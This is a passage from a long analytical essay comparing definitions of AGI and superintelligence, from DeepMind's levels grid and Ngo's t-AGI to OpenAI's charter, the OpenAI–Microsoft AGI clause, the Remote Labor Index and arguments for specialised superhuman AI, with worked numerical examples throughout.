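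Rival definitions of AGI fit at different levels of the grid. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that language models were already AGI in 2023 fits the Emerging level. Legg's early description of AGI, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, fits the Competent level. Morris and colleagues put OpenAI's definition, which concerns economically valuable work, at Exceptional. Autonomy has a separate scale, from a tool that a person fully controls to an independent agent, because people don't have to give a system all the autonomy its capabilities make possible.

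A percentile ranks a system against people but does not measure how much better or worse it is. If a million people have some skill, 10,000 are better than the 99th percentile, and the next level requires a system to beat them all. The comparison group is also easy to lose track of. Morris and colleagues justify the Expert rating for DALL-E 2 on the grounds that it makes better images than most people can draw, but their rule requires it to beat 90% of people who can draw.

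They also do not specify what share of tasks a general system must manage, and they lack a category between narrow and general systems. They expect the required share to be very high but probably below 100%, since no human is good at everything either.

### What DeepMind researchers have since changed

One revision only renamed level 4, previously called "Virtuoso". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the grid, proposes a more important revision. It would compare AI with a representative sample of adults who have completed secondary school. The adults and the AI would use the same tools and take the same tests, which would cover ten faculties, including perception, learning, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking).

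Each system would get a profile of ten percentiles instead of one level. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. Meeting either standard requires less skill than the grid does, because the sample includes people who have never practised the task, but more breadth, because a system with one weak faculty would fall short. The paper gives only hypothetical profiles. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests, especially for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

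They considered requiring a system to beat the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. This is a problem for the grid's top row, because a sample of a few thousand adults would probably contain no world-class mathematician. A system could beat everyone in the sample and still lose to many people outside it.

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) now treat an AGI level as a floor, with possible spikes of much greater ability in some areas. They suggest that a system with a Competent floor and the right spikes could replace workers in some sectors before anyone builds Expert AGI. The original grid linked replacing human labour to the Exceptional level, two rows above Competent.

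### Adding time and colleagues

A percentile doesn't show how long the people had to do the task. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo builds the time into the definition. A *t*-AGI outperforms the majority of human experts at most kinds of cognitive work when each expert has time *t* for the task. The time limit applies only to the humans. A 1-second AGI has to recognise objects in pictures better than experts who get one second, a 1-hour AGI has to diagnose patients, and a 1-month AGI has to found companies and make scientific discoveries. Ngo thinks a 1-year AGI would beat experts at nearly everything, because people can almost always split longer projects into parts.

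Ngo uses experts because laypeople have so little experience of most tasks. Beating "most humans" at chess means beating people who barely play.

Ngo describes superhuman systems by adding a number of people, *n*. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* humans who work together for time *t*, and superintelligence is roughly a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. The table shows what different groups might do about a city's late buses.

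| Time *t* | People *n* | What they could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 | Notice on a map that two routes overlap |
| 1 minute | 1 | Read a complaint and work out which route it concerns |
| 1 hour | 1 | Explain from a week's records why one route runs late |
| 1 day | 1 | Learn the scheduling software and redraft that route's timetable |
| 1 month | 1 | Draft a consistent timetable for the whole city |
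| 1 month | 10 | Do the same, and also interview drivers and study every major junction |
| 1 year | 1,000 | Redesign the network after simulating thousands of alternatives |
| 1 year | 8 billion | Produce the best plan that humanity could manage in a year |

To qualify for a row, a system has to outperform the people listed there on most tasks of that size, in medicine and law as well as bus planning.

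Performance levels defined by a number of people and a length of time don't form a single scale, because people and time aren't interchangeable. A thousand people working for an hour put in as much labour as one person working for about six months. The thousand could watch every bus stop in a city at once, but none of them would have time to understand the network, whereas a planner with six months would. An AI might outperform the thousand people and still do worse than the planner.

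A *t*-AGI has to beat most experts, whereas a (*t*, *n*)-AGI has to beat any group of *n* people. When *n* = 1, that includes the best person alive, so a (1 day, 1)-AGI is considerably harder to build than a 1-day AGI.

In 2023 Ngo judged that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, nearly 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs. One of readers' two main objections was that an expert can draw on years of learning in a single second. For example, the physicist Edward Witten could instantly answer questions about string theory using intuitions built up over a career. Ngo replied that questions about one expert's private research are an unfair test, and that a month of original research counts as a one-month task.

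The same reader then pointed out that one-month tasks vary widely. Summarising a 10,000-page book takes a person about a month, and working out the principles of a new kind of device might too, but an AI could be able to write the summary long before it could do the research. Ngo agreed that AIs wouldn't become capable of all such tasks at once, but still expected them to do so closer together than people would otherwise predict. Completing one month-long project therefore doesn't show that an AI is a 1-month AGI, which has to beat experts at most such projects, including those that require new ideas.

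The other objection was that learning a profession, such as surgery, takes longer than a year. An AI might be able to do every existing job but be unable to learn new ones, and then employers would still need people. Splitting the work into parts doesn't obviously help, because each stage of training builds on the last.

### A research field with ten years and 2010 technology

Genewein and colleagues define AGI as median human performance on most cognitive tasks and equate this with the grid's Competent level. But Competent means the median of *skilled* adults, and the median adult can't write code, translate Japanese or read an X-ray. A system that only matched the median adult at such tasks would be Emerging on the grid. The two papers therefore use the same label for different thresholds, although both come from DeepMind and share an author, Shane Legg.

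Their definition of superintelligence is much more demanding. On virtually all tasks of human interest, the system must reliably beat a well-coordinated group of tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on that task with the technology available in 2010. Such a group is about the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation. The system should also be at least ten times as fast, finishing within a year. It may consist of millions of copies working together.

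The 2010 date keeps the standard constant. People become more capable as their tools and textbooks improve, so a system that outperforms today's experts might not outperform the experts of 2035. With enough time and good enough technology, a group could even build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem. No AI could then count as superintelligent, because the humans could always match it by building another. Genewein and colleagues consider ten years, starting from 2010, too short for a group to build one.

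Ngo sets no such date. Eight billion people could use today's AI, so each new public model makes a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI harder to build.

A fixed date makes the definition more stable but impossible to test directly, since nobody can assemble tens of thousands of experts and restrict them to the technology of 2010. What real research fields achieved in the 2010s is a rough guide. Those researchers gained newer tools as the decade went on, so their results may overstate what the imagined group could do. They also competed, duplicated work and pursued many problems at once, which biases the estimate downward.

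Genewein and colleagues considered an alternative test, "human obsolescence", under which an AI is superintelligent if it does virtually as well alone as with a large group of humans helping it. They rejected it partly because it could set the bar far higher. If people learn to add something useful even to very powerful AI, a system could beat every human organisation and still fail the test. They also found the name misleading, because even if humans had no cognitive work left to contribute, they would still be needed to use the AI for things that humans find worthwhile.

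The rejected test has the practical advantage that researchers could run it on a small scale now, by giving some problems to an AI alone and similar ones to the same AI with expert help. But the result would depend on how skilled people had become at working with AI, so the standard would change over time, which the 2010 date prevents.

### Top experts, Nobel laureates and one table

An entire research field can do far more than the median human. Genewein and colleagues say that a system at expert level across a broad range of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, between their definitions of AGI and ASI. Others set their main threshold somewhere between the median human and the research field.

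The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, reserves "full" AGI for a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. It must also learn new skills and transfer them to new domains. Aguirre points out that no human meets this standard, which describes the abilities a large group of top experts would have if combined. He labels less capable systems weak AGI if they perform at the average human level, and partial AGI if they perform most tasks at expert level but with limited autonomy. Superintelligence must outperform humanity's collective expertise.

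Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks with all the tools a remote worker has, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", though he expects slow experiments and other bottlenecks to limit what it could achieve. Aguirre borrows the phrase to describe the bare minimum for superintelligence, a large number of AGIs that each surpass the top experts and run at 100 times human speed.

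Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence requires breadth and a large margin over human performance. Wikipedia illustrates the breadth requirement with Fritz, a chess program that is far better than people at chess but isn't a superintelligence because it can't do anything else. Bostrom also allows for superintelligent groups, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Collective superintelligence* describes as many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing mind across many general domains. Amodei's millions of copies might qualify as a group even if no single copy did.

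Three hypothetical systems show how much these definitions differ. Solo One matches the median adult at every cognitive task. Solo Two is slightly better than the best living human at every cognitive task, however long, but it runs as a single copy at human speed. Swarm is a million well-coordinated copies of Solo Two, each running at 50 times human speed.

| Definition | Solo One | Solo Two | Swarm |
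|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI grid (2023) | Emerging AGI | Superintelligence | Superintelligence |
| *t*-AGI and (*t*, *n*)-AGI | At most a *t*-AGI for very short *t* | 1-year AGI | Superintelligence only if it may take long enough |
| DeepMind's 2026 definitions | AGI | Between AGI and superintelligence | Probably superintelligence |
| Aguirre's grades | Weak AGI | Full AGI | Superintelligence |
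| Amodei's powerful AI | No | Smart enough, but lacks the copies and speed | Yes |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | No | Depends on which humans it must greatly exceed | Probably, as a collective |

Solo Two is a superintelligence on DeepMind's 2023 grid and an AGI under Aguirre's definition. DeepMind's 2026 definitions put it between AGI and superintelligence. Someone who predicts AGI by a certain year could therefore mean Solo One or Solo Two, which would have very different effects.

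In one year, Swarm's copies do the equivalent of 50 million years of work. DeepMind's comparison group of 20,000 experts does 200,000 years of work in a decade, so Swarm does 250 times as much work in a tenth of the time. Humanity has 8 billion years of labour available annually, 160 times as much as Swarm, although few people are experts in any given problem. Ngo's definition sets no deadline for the AI, so Swarm could make up the difference by working for 160 years. Few people would call that superintelligence, and DeepMind's requirement of a tenfold speed-up excludes it.

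### How large a lead is superhuman?

Solo Two is only slightly better than the best human, and the grid has no minimum lead. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, offers a formula for the superhuman margin. An AI and a team of experts do the same *N* tasks from one field under the same conditions. Let *a* be the AI's average score, *e* the experts' average score, and *σ* the standard deviation of the difference between their scores from task to task. Then

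*z* = (*a* − *e*) / (*σ* / √*N*)

The denominator is the standard error, which measures how much the average lead would vary by chance across different sets of *N* similar tasks. Chojecki suggests a pass mark of 2, which is close to the usual 95% standard for statistical significance. One part of the rule for superintelligence requires a pass in 95% of fields, and another requires a pass in all of them. The system must also meet conditions on matters such as cost and self-improvement.

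However, *z* grows with the number of tasks. In this invented example, scores run from 0 to 100 and *σ* is 10.

| AI's lead over the experts | Number of tasks | Standard error | *z* | Superhuman at 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 25 | 2 | 0.25 | No |
| 0.5 points | 400 | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| 0.5 points | 1,600 | 0.25 | 2 | Yes |
| 5 points | 9 | 3.3 | 1.5 | No |

The first three rows describe the same AI with the same half-point lead. It becomes "superhuman" because the testers added more tasks. The AI in the last row has a lead ten times as large but fails because the test was short. A high *z* is good evidence that a lead is real, but not that it is large enough to matter.

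One remedy is to decide in advance on the smallest lead that would matter, *m*, and to require

(*a* − *e* − *m*) / (*σ* / √*N*) ≥ 2

If *m* is 5 points, the half-point lead fails no matter how many tasks the testers add. A 10-point lead over 25 tasks passes, with a result of 2.5.

Another remedy is to measure the lead relative to how much people's scores vary. In their 2026 paper, Morris and colleagues subtract the average human score from the AI's and divide by the standard deviation of human scores. Adding tasks makes this figure more precise but doesn't systematically increase it. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 15 questions, the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, or 1.99 standard deviations above average, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25, or 2.29 above. On ARC-AGI-1, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.02 standard deviations below the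 human average and Gemini 3 Pro was 0.47 above it.

This measure still works poorly at the top of the scale, where superintelligence would be. A perfect score of 15 on AIME is only 2.5 standard deviations above average, so no system could show a larger lead on that test. The people who take it are strong secondary-school students, whose expertise is modest. Morris and colleagues also suggest capping every result at about 3 standard deviations to stop extreme scores from dominating a profile. The cap is reasonable for describing uneven abilities, but it would give the same mark to a system just above it and one far above it.

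Some tasks limit how well anyone can perform. Even a perfect player can't beat a careful human at noughts and crosses, which is one reason most definitions of superintelligence refer to "virtually all" tasks. Two systems that both achieve the best possible result can still differ in speed. If an AI and a research field both solve a problem completely, DeepMind's definition still requires the AI to do it in a tenth of the time the field takes.

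## Definitions by economic result: work replaced, profit and growth

Economic definitions of AGI set the threshold at a certain amount of work replaced, profit earned or growth caused. They take the point of view of an employer thinking of replacing an accounts clerk with software, who cares more about whether the accounts will get done, and at what price, than about the software's percentile rank.

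### The employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing Turing's imitation game with an "employment test". To pass, machines must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. The test measures progress by the fraction of these jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson's lecture slides list sample jobs, including receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer, as well as two that need a body, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper.

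*What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, ranks this test as harder than both the coffee test and Goertzel's "robot college student test", in which a robot enrols at a university, takes the same classes as other students and earns a degree.

Nilsson asked what machines could do, not whether employers were using them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, separates capability from deployment, and both from the transformation of society. The distinction between capability and deployment explains part of the 69-year gap between the survey forecasts for machines that can do every task and for the full automation of labour, since the second also requires businesses to adopt the machines. Between one survey and the next, the first forecast moved 13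 years earlier and the second 48 years earlier.

### OpenAI's charter, phrase by phrase

The best-known economic definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years, and estimating that chance requires a definition of AGI.

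People who repeat the definition tend to change it. Fortune (2025) paraphrased it as doing most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks "as well or better than a human", which excludes physical work and requires the AI only to match humans, not outperform them. Sarma and colleagues also count matching humans as enough. Todd reads the definition as meaning that an employer would prefer the AI for almost any job, which is much stricter than "most".

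"Most" is ambiguous, because work can be counted in tasks, hours or wages. Suppose a town has 1,000 kinds of paid task and a wage bill of $100 million a year. An AI system outperforms people at 600 of the tasks, all desk work.

| Kind of work | Share of tasks | Share of hours | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk work the AI does better | 60% | 40% | 55% |
| Desk work people do better | 10% | 10% | 15% |
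| Physical work | 30% | 50% | 30% |

The system is AGI if "most" refers to tasks or wages, but not if it refers to hours. If physical work is excluded, the system also qualifies by hours, with 40 of the remaining 50 points. None of these measures includes unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children, even though it has obvious economic value.

The charter also sets no limit on what the AI may cost. By contrast, Todd's list of the kinds of AI that would matter most includes one that does most economically important remote work "for the same or lower cost as a skilled human". He excludes tasks that people value largely because a human does them, such as some kinds of art.

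### What happens when the price falls

Another problem is that wages change once the AI starts doing the work. In January the town's AI takes over the tasks in the top row of the table, for which workers used to earn $55 million a year. Competition between AI suppliers then cuts the price of these tasks by 80%. If the residents buy as much as before, they now spend $11 million on these tasks and still spend $45 million on all other work. The AI's tasks then make up 11/56, or about 20%, of the value of the town's work. If the residents spend the $44 million they saved on roofing and haircuts, the AI's share is 11%.

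So a system that outperformed people at most economically valuable work in January no longer does a year later, even though it has lost none of its abilities. An identical system released in December would never have qualified.

The general rule is short. Let *w* be the share of wages that the AI's tasks earned at the start, and *k* the later spending on those tasks divided by the earlier spending. Their new share is

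*wk* / (*wk* + 1 − *w*)

and it stays above one half only if *k* is greater than (1 − *w*)/*w*. With *w* at 0.55, spending on the tasks can fall by no more than about 18%. After a price cut of 80%, the residents would have to buy more than four times as much to keep it that high. They might well do so. When translation costs almost nothing, people translate things they would never have paid for. The AI's share can therefore go up or down depending on what customers want, and neither movement says anything about its abilities.

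Fixing the list of tasks, and the weight of each, at a stated date solves this problem. If the definition weights tasks by the wages people earned in 2018, the AI's tasks count for 55% however cheap they become. Statisticians do something similar when they measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods. DeepMind's superintelligence definition also uses a fixed reference point, the technology of 2010.

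A fixed list of jobs ignores any work that people invent later. A collection of narrow programs could do every job of 2018 and still be unable to do the jobs of 2030. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, give the example of the electronic calculator, which replaced human calculators but could not do the jobs those workers took next. They think AI is different because a system that could do all current remote work, provided nobody had tuned it to the test, would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs as well. That is plausible, but it means that the economic definition also needs a test of generality.

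### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, a definition of AGI affected who could use OpenAI's technology. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to raise money for computing power. This meant Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, as Willison (2026) describes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

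OpenAI's board had the sole power to declare that the company had achieved AGI. Microsoft, which eventually invested more than $13 billion, reportedly worried that OpenAI would do so too early, according to Fortune. The worry was understandable because the charter's definition was loose enough to support a declaration on several readings, and OpenAI's own board would choose the reading even though the company stood to gain.

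In a 2023 agreement, the companies apparently dealt with this by adding a profit threshold. In December 2024 The Information, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors, reported that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled. OpenAI had capped those investors' returns, and the maximum came to about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as an addition to a condition much like the charter's, that the systems outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

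In October 2025, the final decision on whether AGI had been reached passed from OpenAI's board to an independent expert panel, but OpenAI (2025) did not publish the definition the panel would apply. Microsoft kept its right to see OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft was also allowed to pursue AGI on its own. In February 2026, the two companies said the contractual definition was unchanged, but they still did not publish it.

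The arrangement lasted six months, until OpenAI (2026) announced new terms on 27 April 2026. Under these terms, its payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

| Right or payment | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, up to a total cap |
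| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Until 2032, including models built after AGI | Until 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's exclusive right to host OpenAI's programming interface | Until AGI | None; OpenAI may use any cloud provider |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also published new principles for the company that spring, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) noted that they put much less emphasis on AGI than the charter did. By September, when Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, these payments no longer depended on whether AGI had arrived.

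### Profit as a test of capability

Profit is a poor guide to what an AI can do. Suppose a hypothetical system, Ledger, does a billion hours of office work a year and costs $2 an hour to run. With no competitors, its owner charges $22 an hour, makes $20 billion a year and reaches $100 billion in total profit in five years. If a rival offers an equally good system at $3 an hour, Ledger can still do exactly the same work, but its owner has to match that price, makes $1 billion a year and needs a century to reach the same total. Both figures ignore the cost of developing Ledger, which would make the second case look even worse.

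Market size affects profit as much as competition does. A program that read damaged ancient scrolls better than any scholar would be a remarkable achievement but would have very few customers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, and nobody took that as a sign of AGI.

The reported wording is ambiguous because it refers to systems with the *ability* to generate the profits. If that means profits already earned, the definition could not be met until OpenAI had earned them, and The Decoder reports that the company did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. If it means profits that a system could earn in future, someone has to forecast prices, competition and demand years ahead, and experts could disagree about that forecast for years.

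Parties to a contract might still prefer a profit test to a capability test. Accountants can audit profits and courts regularly handle disputes about them, whereas no court has experience in ruling on general intelligence. The profit test also protected investors, because OpenAI could not use AGI to cut them off before it was able to earn them their full return. In a 2023 spoof quoted by Willison, the columnist Matt Levine imagines the parting: OpenAI pays its investors their capped return, says "bye" and goes back to running a superintelligence for the benefit of humanity.

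For this purpose, the number had to be hard for one side to manipulate, but it did not have to measure intelligence. It was still imperfect, since OpenAI could postpone its profits by spending more on research. The fixed dates that replaced it are harder to manipulate and have no connection with AI.

### Transformative AI

Other definitions concern the whole economy rather than a single company. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk and philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" as AI capable of causing social and economic change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Todd likes the term because it describes what most people who worry about AGI are worried about. It can also cover systems that are not very general, such as an AI that is superb at scientific research but useless at most other jobs.

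Todd argues that AGI might change growth because an AI that can do almost everything a person can do is more like an additional worker than a tool. Tools such as electricity, computers and the internet made workers more productive, and the economy kept growing at about 2% a year. If AI workers can also do research and build more chips and power plants, each round of growth leads to a faster one.

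A definition based on growth can set a numerical threshold, such as the world economy growing by 20% a year for several years. At that rate an economy doubles in less than four years, compared with 35 years at 2%. A threshold makes the test clearer, but meeting it wouldn't show that AI caused the growth. Guyana's economy, for example, grew by more than 60% in 2022 because of offshore oil.

The main weakness is that people can recognise transformative AI only after it has had its effect. Growth statistics arrive late, and a single fast year might be a recovery from a slump. Historians settled on the idea of an industrial revolution long after the first factories opened. The words "capable of causing" seem to avoid this delay, but they turn the definition into a prediction, and Todd concedes that people can't tell from the term which systems would be transformative. A system's effect also depends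 on how people respond to it. If governments banned a system as soon as it was finished, it would have no effect on growth, and deciding whether it was transformative would mean judging what would have happened without the ban.

This makes the term useful for explaining why AI matters but nearly useless as an early warning. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments prepare for a range of futures and decide in advance which observable signs should make them reconsider. Their examples are AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own, and AI doing a substantial part of more than half of all AI research. Both could appear well before any change in the growth figures.

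### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index is the closest thing to a direct test of the charter's definition. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released it in October 2025. Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects included redrawing an engagement ring with a different stone, making a 3D model of some earbuds with five animations, and writing a new arrangement of "Singing in the Rain". The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few took more than 100 hours, and the whole collection cost $143,991.

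The AI receives the client's brief and files, cannot ask questions, and submits finished work. Three trained evaluators compare it with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the human's. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is easy when almost all the AI's work fails, and Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to drop as that work improves.

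At launch, the best of the six agents, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, and the worst, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rate of 0.8%. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the deliverables and missing parts in 36%. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

The ambiguity of "most" also affects scores on the index. The projects that Manus completed had cost $1,720, or 1.2% of the total, so its score by money was half its score by number of projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1% of projects, but Sonnet's were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858.

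Mazeika and colleagues include a measure called "autoflation", which uses a fixed list of projects. They take the lowest cost of getting each project done acceptably, by human or AI, and calculate how far the total cost has fallen. If three projects cost $100, $200 and $700, and an AI can do only the first, for $5, the total falls from $1,000 to $905 and autoflation is 9.5%. Cheaper AI raises autoflation, whereas in the town example it made the AI's work count for less.

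Autoflation favors AI, however, because it excludes the cost of failed attempts, which a client can't identify beforehand. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a later test in which Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects with a spending limit of $150 each. A client who reached the limit every time would pay about $950 per acceptable result, compared with an average human price of $633. Most attempts probably cost less than the limit, but someone also has to check them all.

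The best result rose from one project in 40 to about two in five in thirteen months. GPT-6 Astra, the model that prompted the AGI claims in September, scored 20.8%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a rate of 41.3% for the model of that name, released in November 2026.

Part of the rise comes from better working conditions. Most of the first agents had an hour per project. The Center for AI Safety later allowed up to 24 hours, supplied more than 30 professional applications and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. But *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had much more time and software than the original agents and scored only 4%, so much of the improvement since then must come from the models themselves. Anthropic lists 17.9% for Fable 5.1, the immediate predecessor of Fable 5.2.

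Human judges are still important to these figures. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The automated judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while human evaluators scored it at 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software, which is the kind of task that is difficult for AI agents.

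The results also count against definitions that rank AI by the length of the tasks it can do, such as Ngo's *t*-AGI. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. In minutes, the models finished some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly.

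### What the index leaves out

The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, so a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work, let alone of all work. The index excludes tutoring because it involves a client, and project management because it involves a team. It also excludes most legal work, for privacy reasons, and work whose quality takes time to show, such as improving a website's position in search results.

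Some of the omissions make AI look worse. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects. Brand and Burnham, of the research institute Epoch AI, point out that the need to inspect results on a screen weights the index towards design, video and other multimedia work, where models are weak. In February 2026 the top score on the index was 4%. On GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing, the top model equalled or beat professionals 74% of the time. Both benchmarks measure "economically valuable" work, so a claim that AGI had or had not arrived that month could depend on which one was used.

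Both also consist of neat, separate tasks that come with all the necessary information. An employee has to find out what the client really wants, keep track of several projects and remember the company's policies. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even very high scores would change jobs more than eliminate them, with people doing fewer tasks themselves and spending more time delegating and checking work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) has since tested six current models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

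## Whether superhuman ability or generality is the threshold that matters

People who rank superhuman ability above generality claim that the large consequences of AI come from systems being better than any human at certain work, whether or not those systems are general. An AI that would make a poor employee could still have enormous effects if it did one important thing better than anyone alive.

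Anyone who makes the claim has to name the "certain work" that matters and explain what would follow from it, because IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 and little changed outside chess. The claim is also compatible with other routes to large consequences. A million cheap copies of Solo One, the hypothetical system that matches the median adult at every cognitive task, could take over much of the world's office work without outdoing the best human at anything.

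### The case for specialists

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent version of the argument. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is one of its four authors. The paper argues that human intelligence isn't general. It says that evolution made people good at what their ancestors needed to survive, such as walking and planning, and that people mistake these abilities for general intelligence because they can't perceive their own blind spots. The paper even claims that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, because computers play far better.

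When LeCun's side first made this argument, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

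Both sides can be right, because they mean different things by "general". No human could learn every computable task in a lifetime, but few definitions of AGI require that. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the ten-ability test of Hendrycks and colleagues as inconsistent, arguing that human cognition isn't general. This is an objection to the test's name, and GPT-5's score of 57% would be the same under a different one.

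The next step in the paper's argument, that AI doesn't have to be general to be extremely useful, is well supported. AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of proteins, and it has helped biologists a great deal. But biologists decided which proteins to study and what to do with the predictions. AlphaFold therefore shows that a specialized system can be valuable, but not that specialized systems could bring about the largest consequences by themselves.

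Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialists will outperform generalists. They cite the theorem that no learning method is best at every problem, but it gives their claim little support when some problems matter more than others. Their better argument is that a system that divides fixed resources among many tasks has less for each.

How much this matters depends on what the tasks have in common. Suppose there are *n* tasks, and each needs *c* units of training that would serve all of them, such as learning to read, plus *d* units of its own. Separate specialists need *n*(*c* + *d*) units, while one system that learns every task needs *c* + *nd*. With ten tasks, *c* = 80 and *d* = 20, the specialists need 1,000 units and the generalist needs 280. But a single specialist with 280 units could use 200 of them on its own task, ten times as many as the generalist uses on that task. If further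 practice still helps, the specialist will be better at it.

The paper allows one exception, which is that a broad system could match a specialist if it sent each request to a specialised part of itself, as many large language models already do. This is a large concession, because definitions of AGI judge a system by what it can do, whatever its internal structure. Similarly, a hospital that can treat almost any illness because it employs specialists is still a general hospital.

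### Does "adaptable" bring generality back?

Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as a target instead of AGI. An SAI is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. It doesn't need these skills in advance, and the proposed measure of progress is how fast it acquires them.

This requirement is very broad because "any task humans can do" includes physical work, which the ten-ability test leaves out. The system must also learn to beat people, while most definitions of AGI require it to match them. The paper's summary limits the requirement to anything *important* that people can do, but that still excludes AlphaFold, which can't learn to diagnose a patient. A single system that met the definition could learn both protein folding and laundry folding, although the paper's slogan is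 that these should be jobs for two different AIs.

So "adaptable" does bring generality back, but as the range of things a system can learn, while other definitions consider the range of things it can already do. The paper comes close to agreeing when it describes its definition as most similar to Chollet's, which measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Its definition differs from his over the word "general" and the use of humans as the benchmark.

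They favour having engineers compose specialised modules into larger systems, so they could reply that an SAI might be a system that builds a new, narrow specialist for each job. But the part of that system that works out what a new job requires and quickly builds a specialist for it, whatever the job is, would be general.

SAI is also harder to measure than the paper suggests. Suppose one system takes an hour to surpass people at translation and 1,000 hours to surpass them at surgery, while another takes 100 hours for each. The second is faster by the arithmetic mean (100 hours against about 500), but the first is faster by the geometric mean (about 32 hours against 100). The paper doesn't say how to average times across tasks or how fast a system must be to pass, and it deliberately leaves open what makes a task useful. It criticizes OpenAI's charter definition because testing it would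 require an ever-growing list of tasks, but measuring how fast a system adapts would require drawing tasks from the same list.

The paper's technical forecast has held up less well than its main argument. The paper argues that language models probably can't manage long tasks, because a model with an error probability of *e* at each step has a probability of (1 − *e*)^*n* of completing *n* steps without an error. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is about 1 in 23,000. The formula assumes that mistakes are never corrected, but models can check their work and start again, and software can help them. Genewein and colleagues mention that an AI system produced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers, in a form that a proof-checking program could verify line by line.

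### Human-level reasoning at a computer's speed

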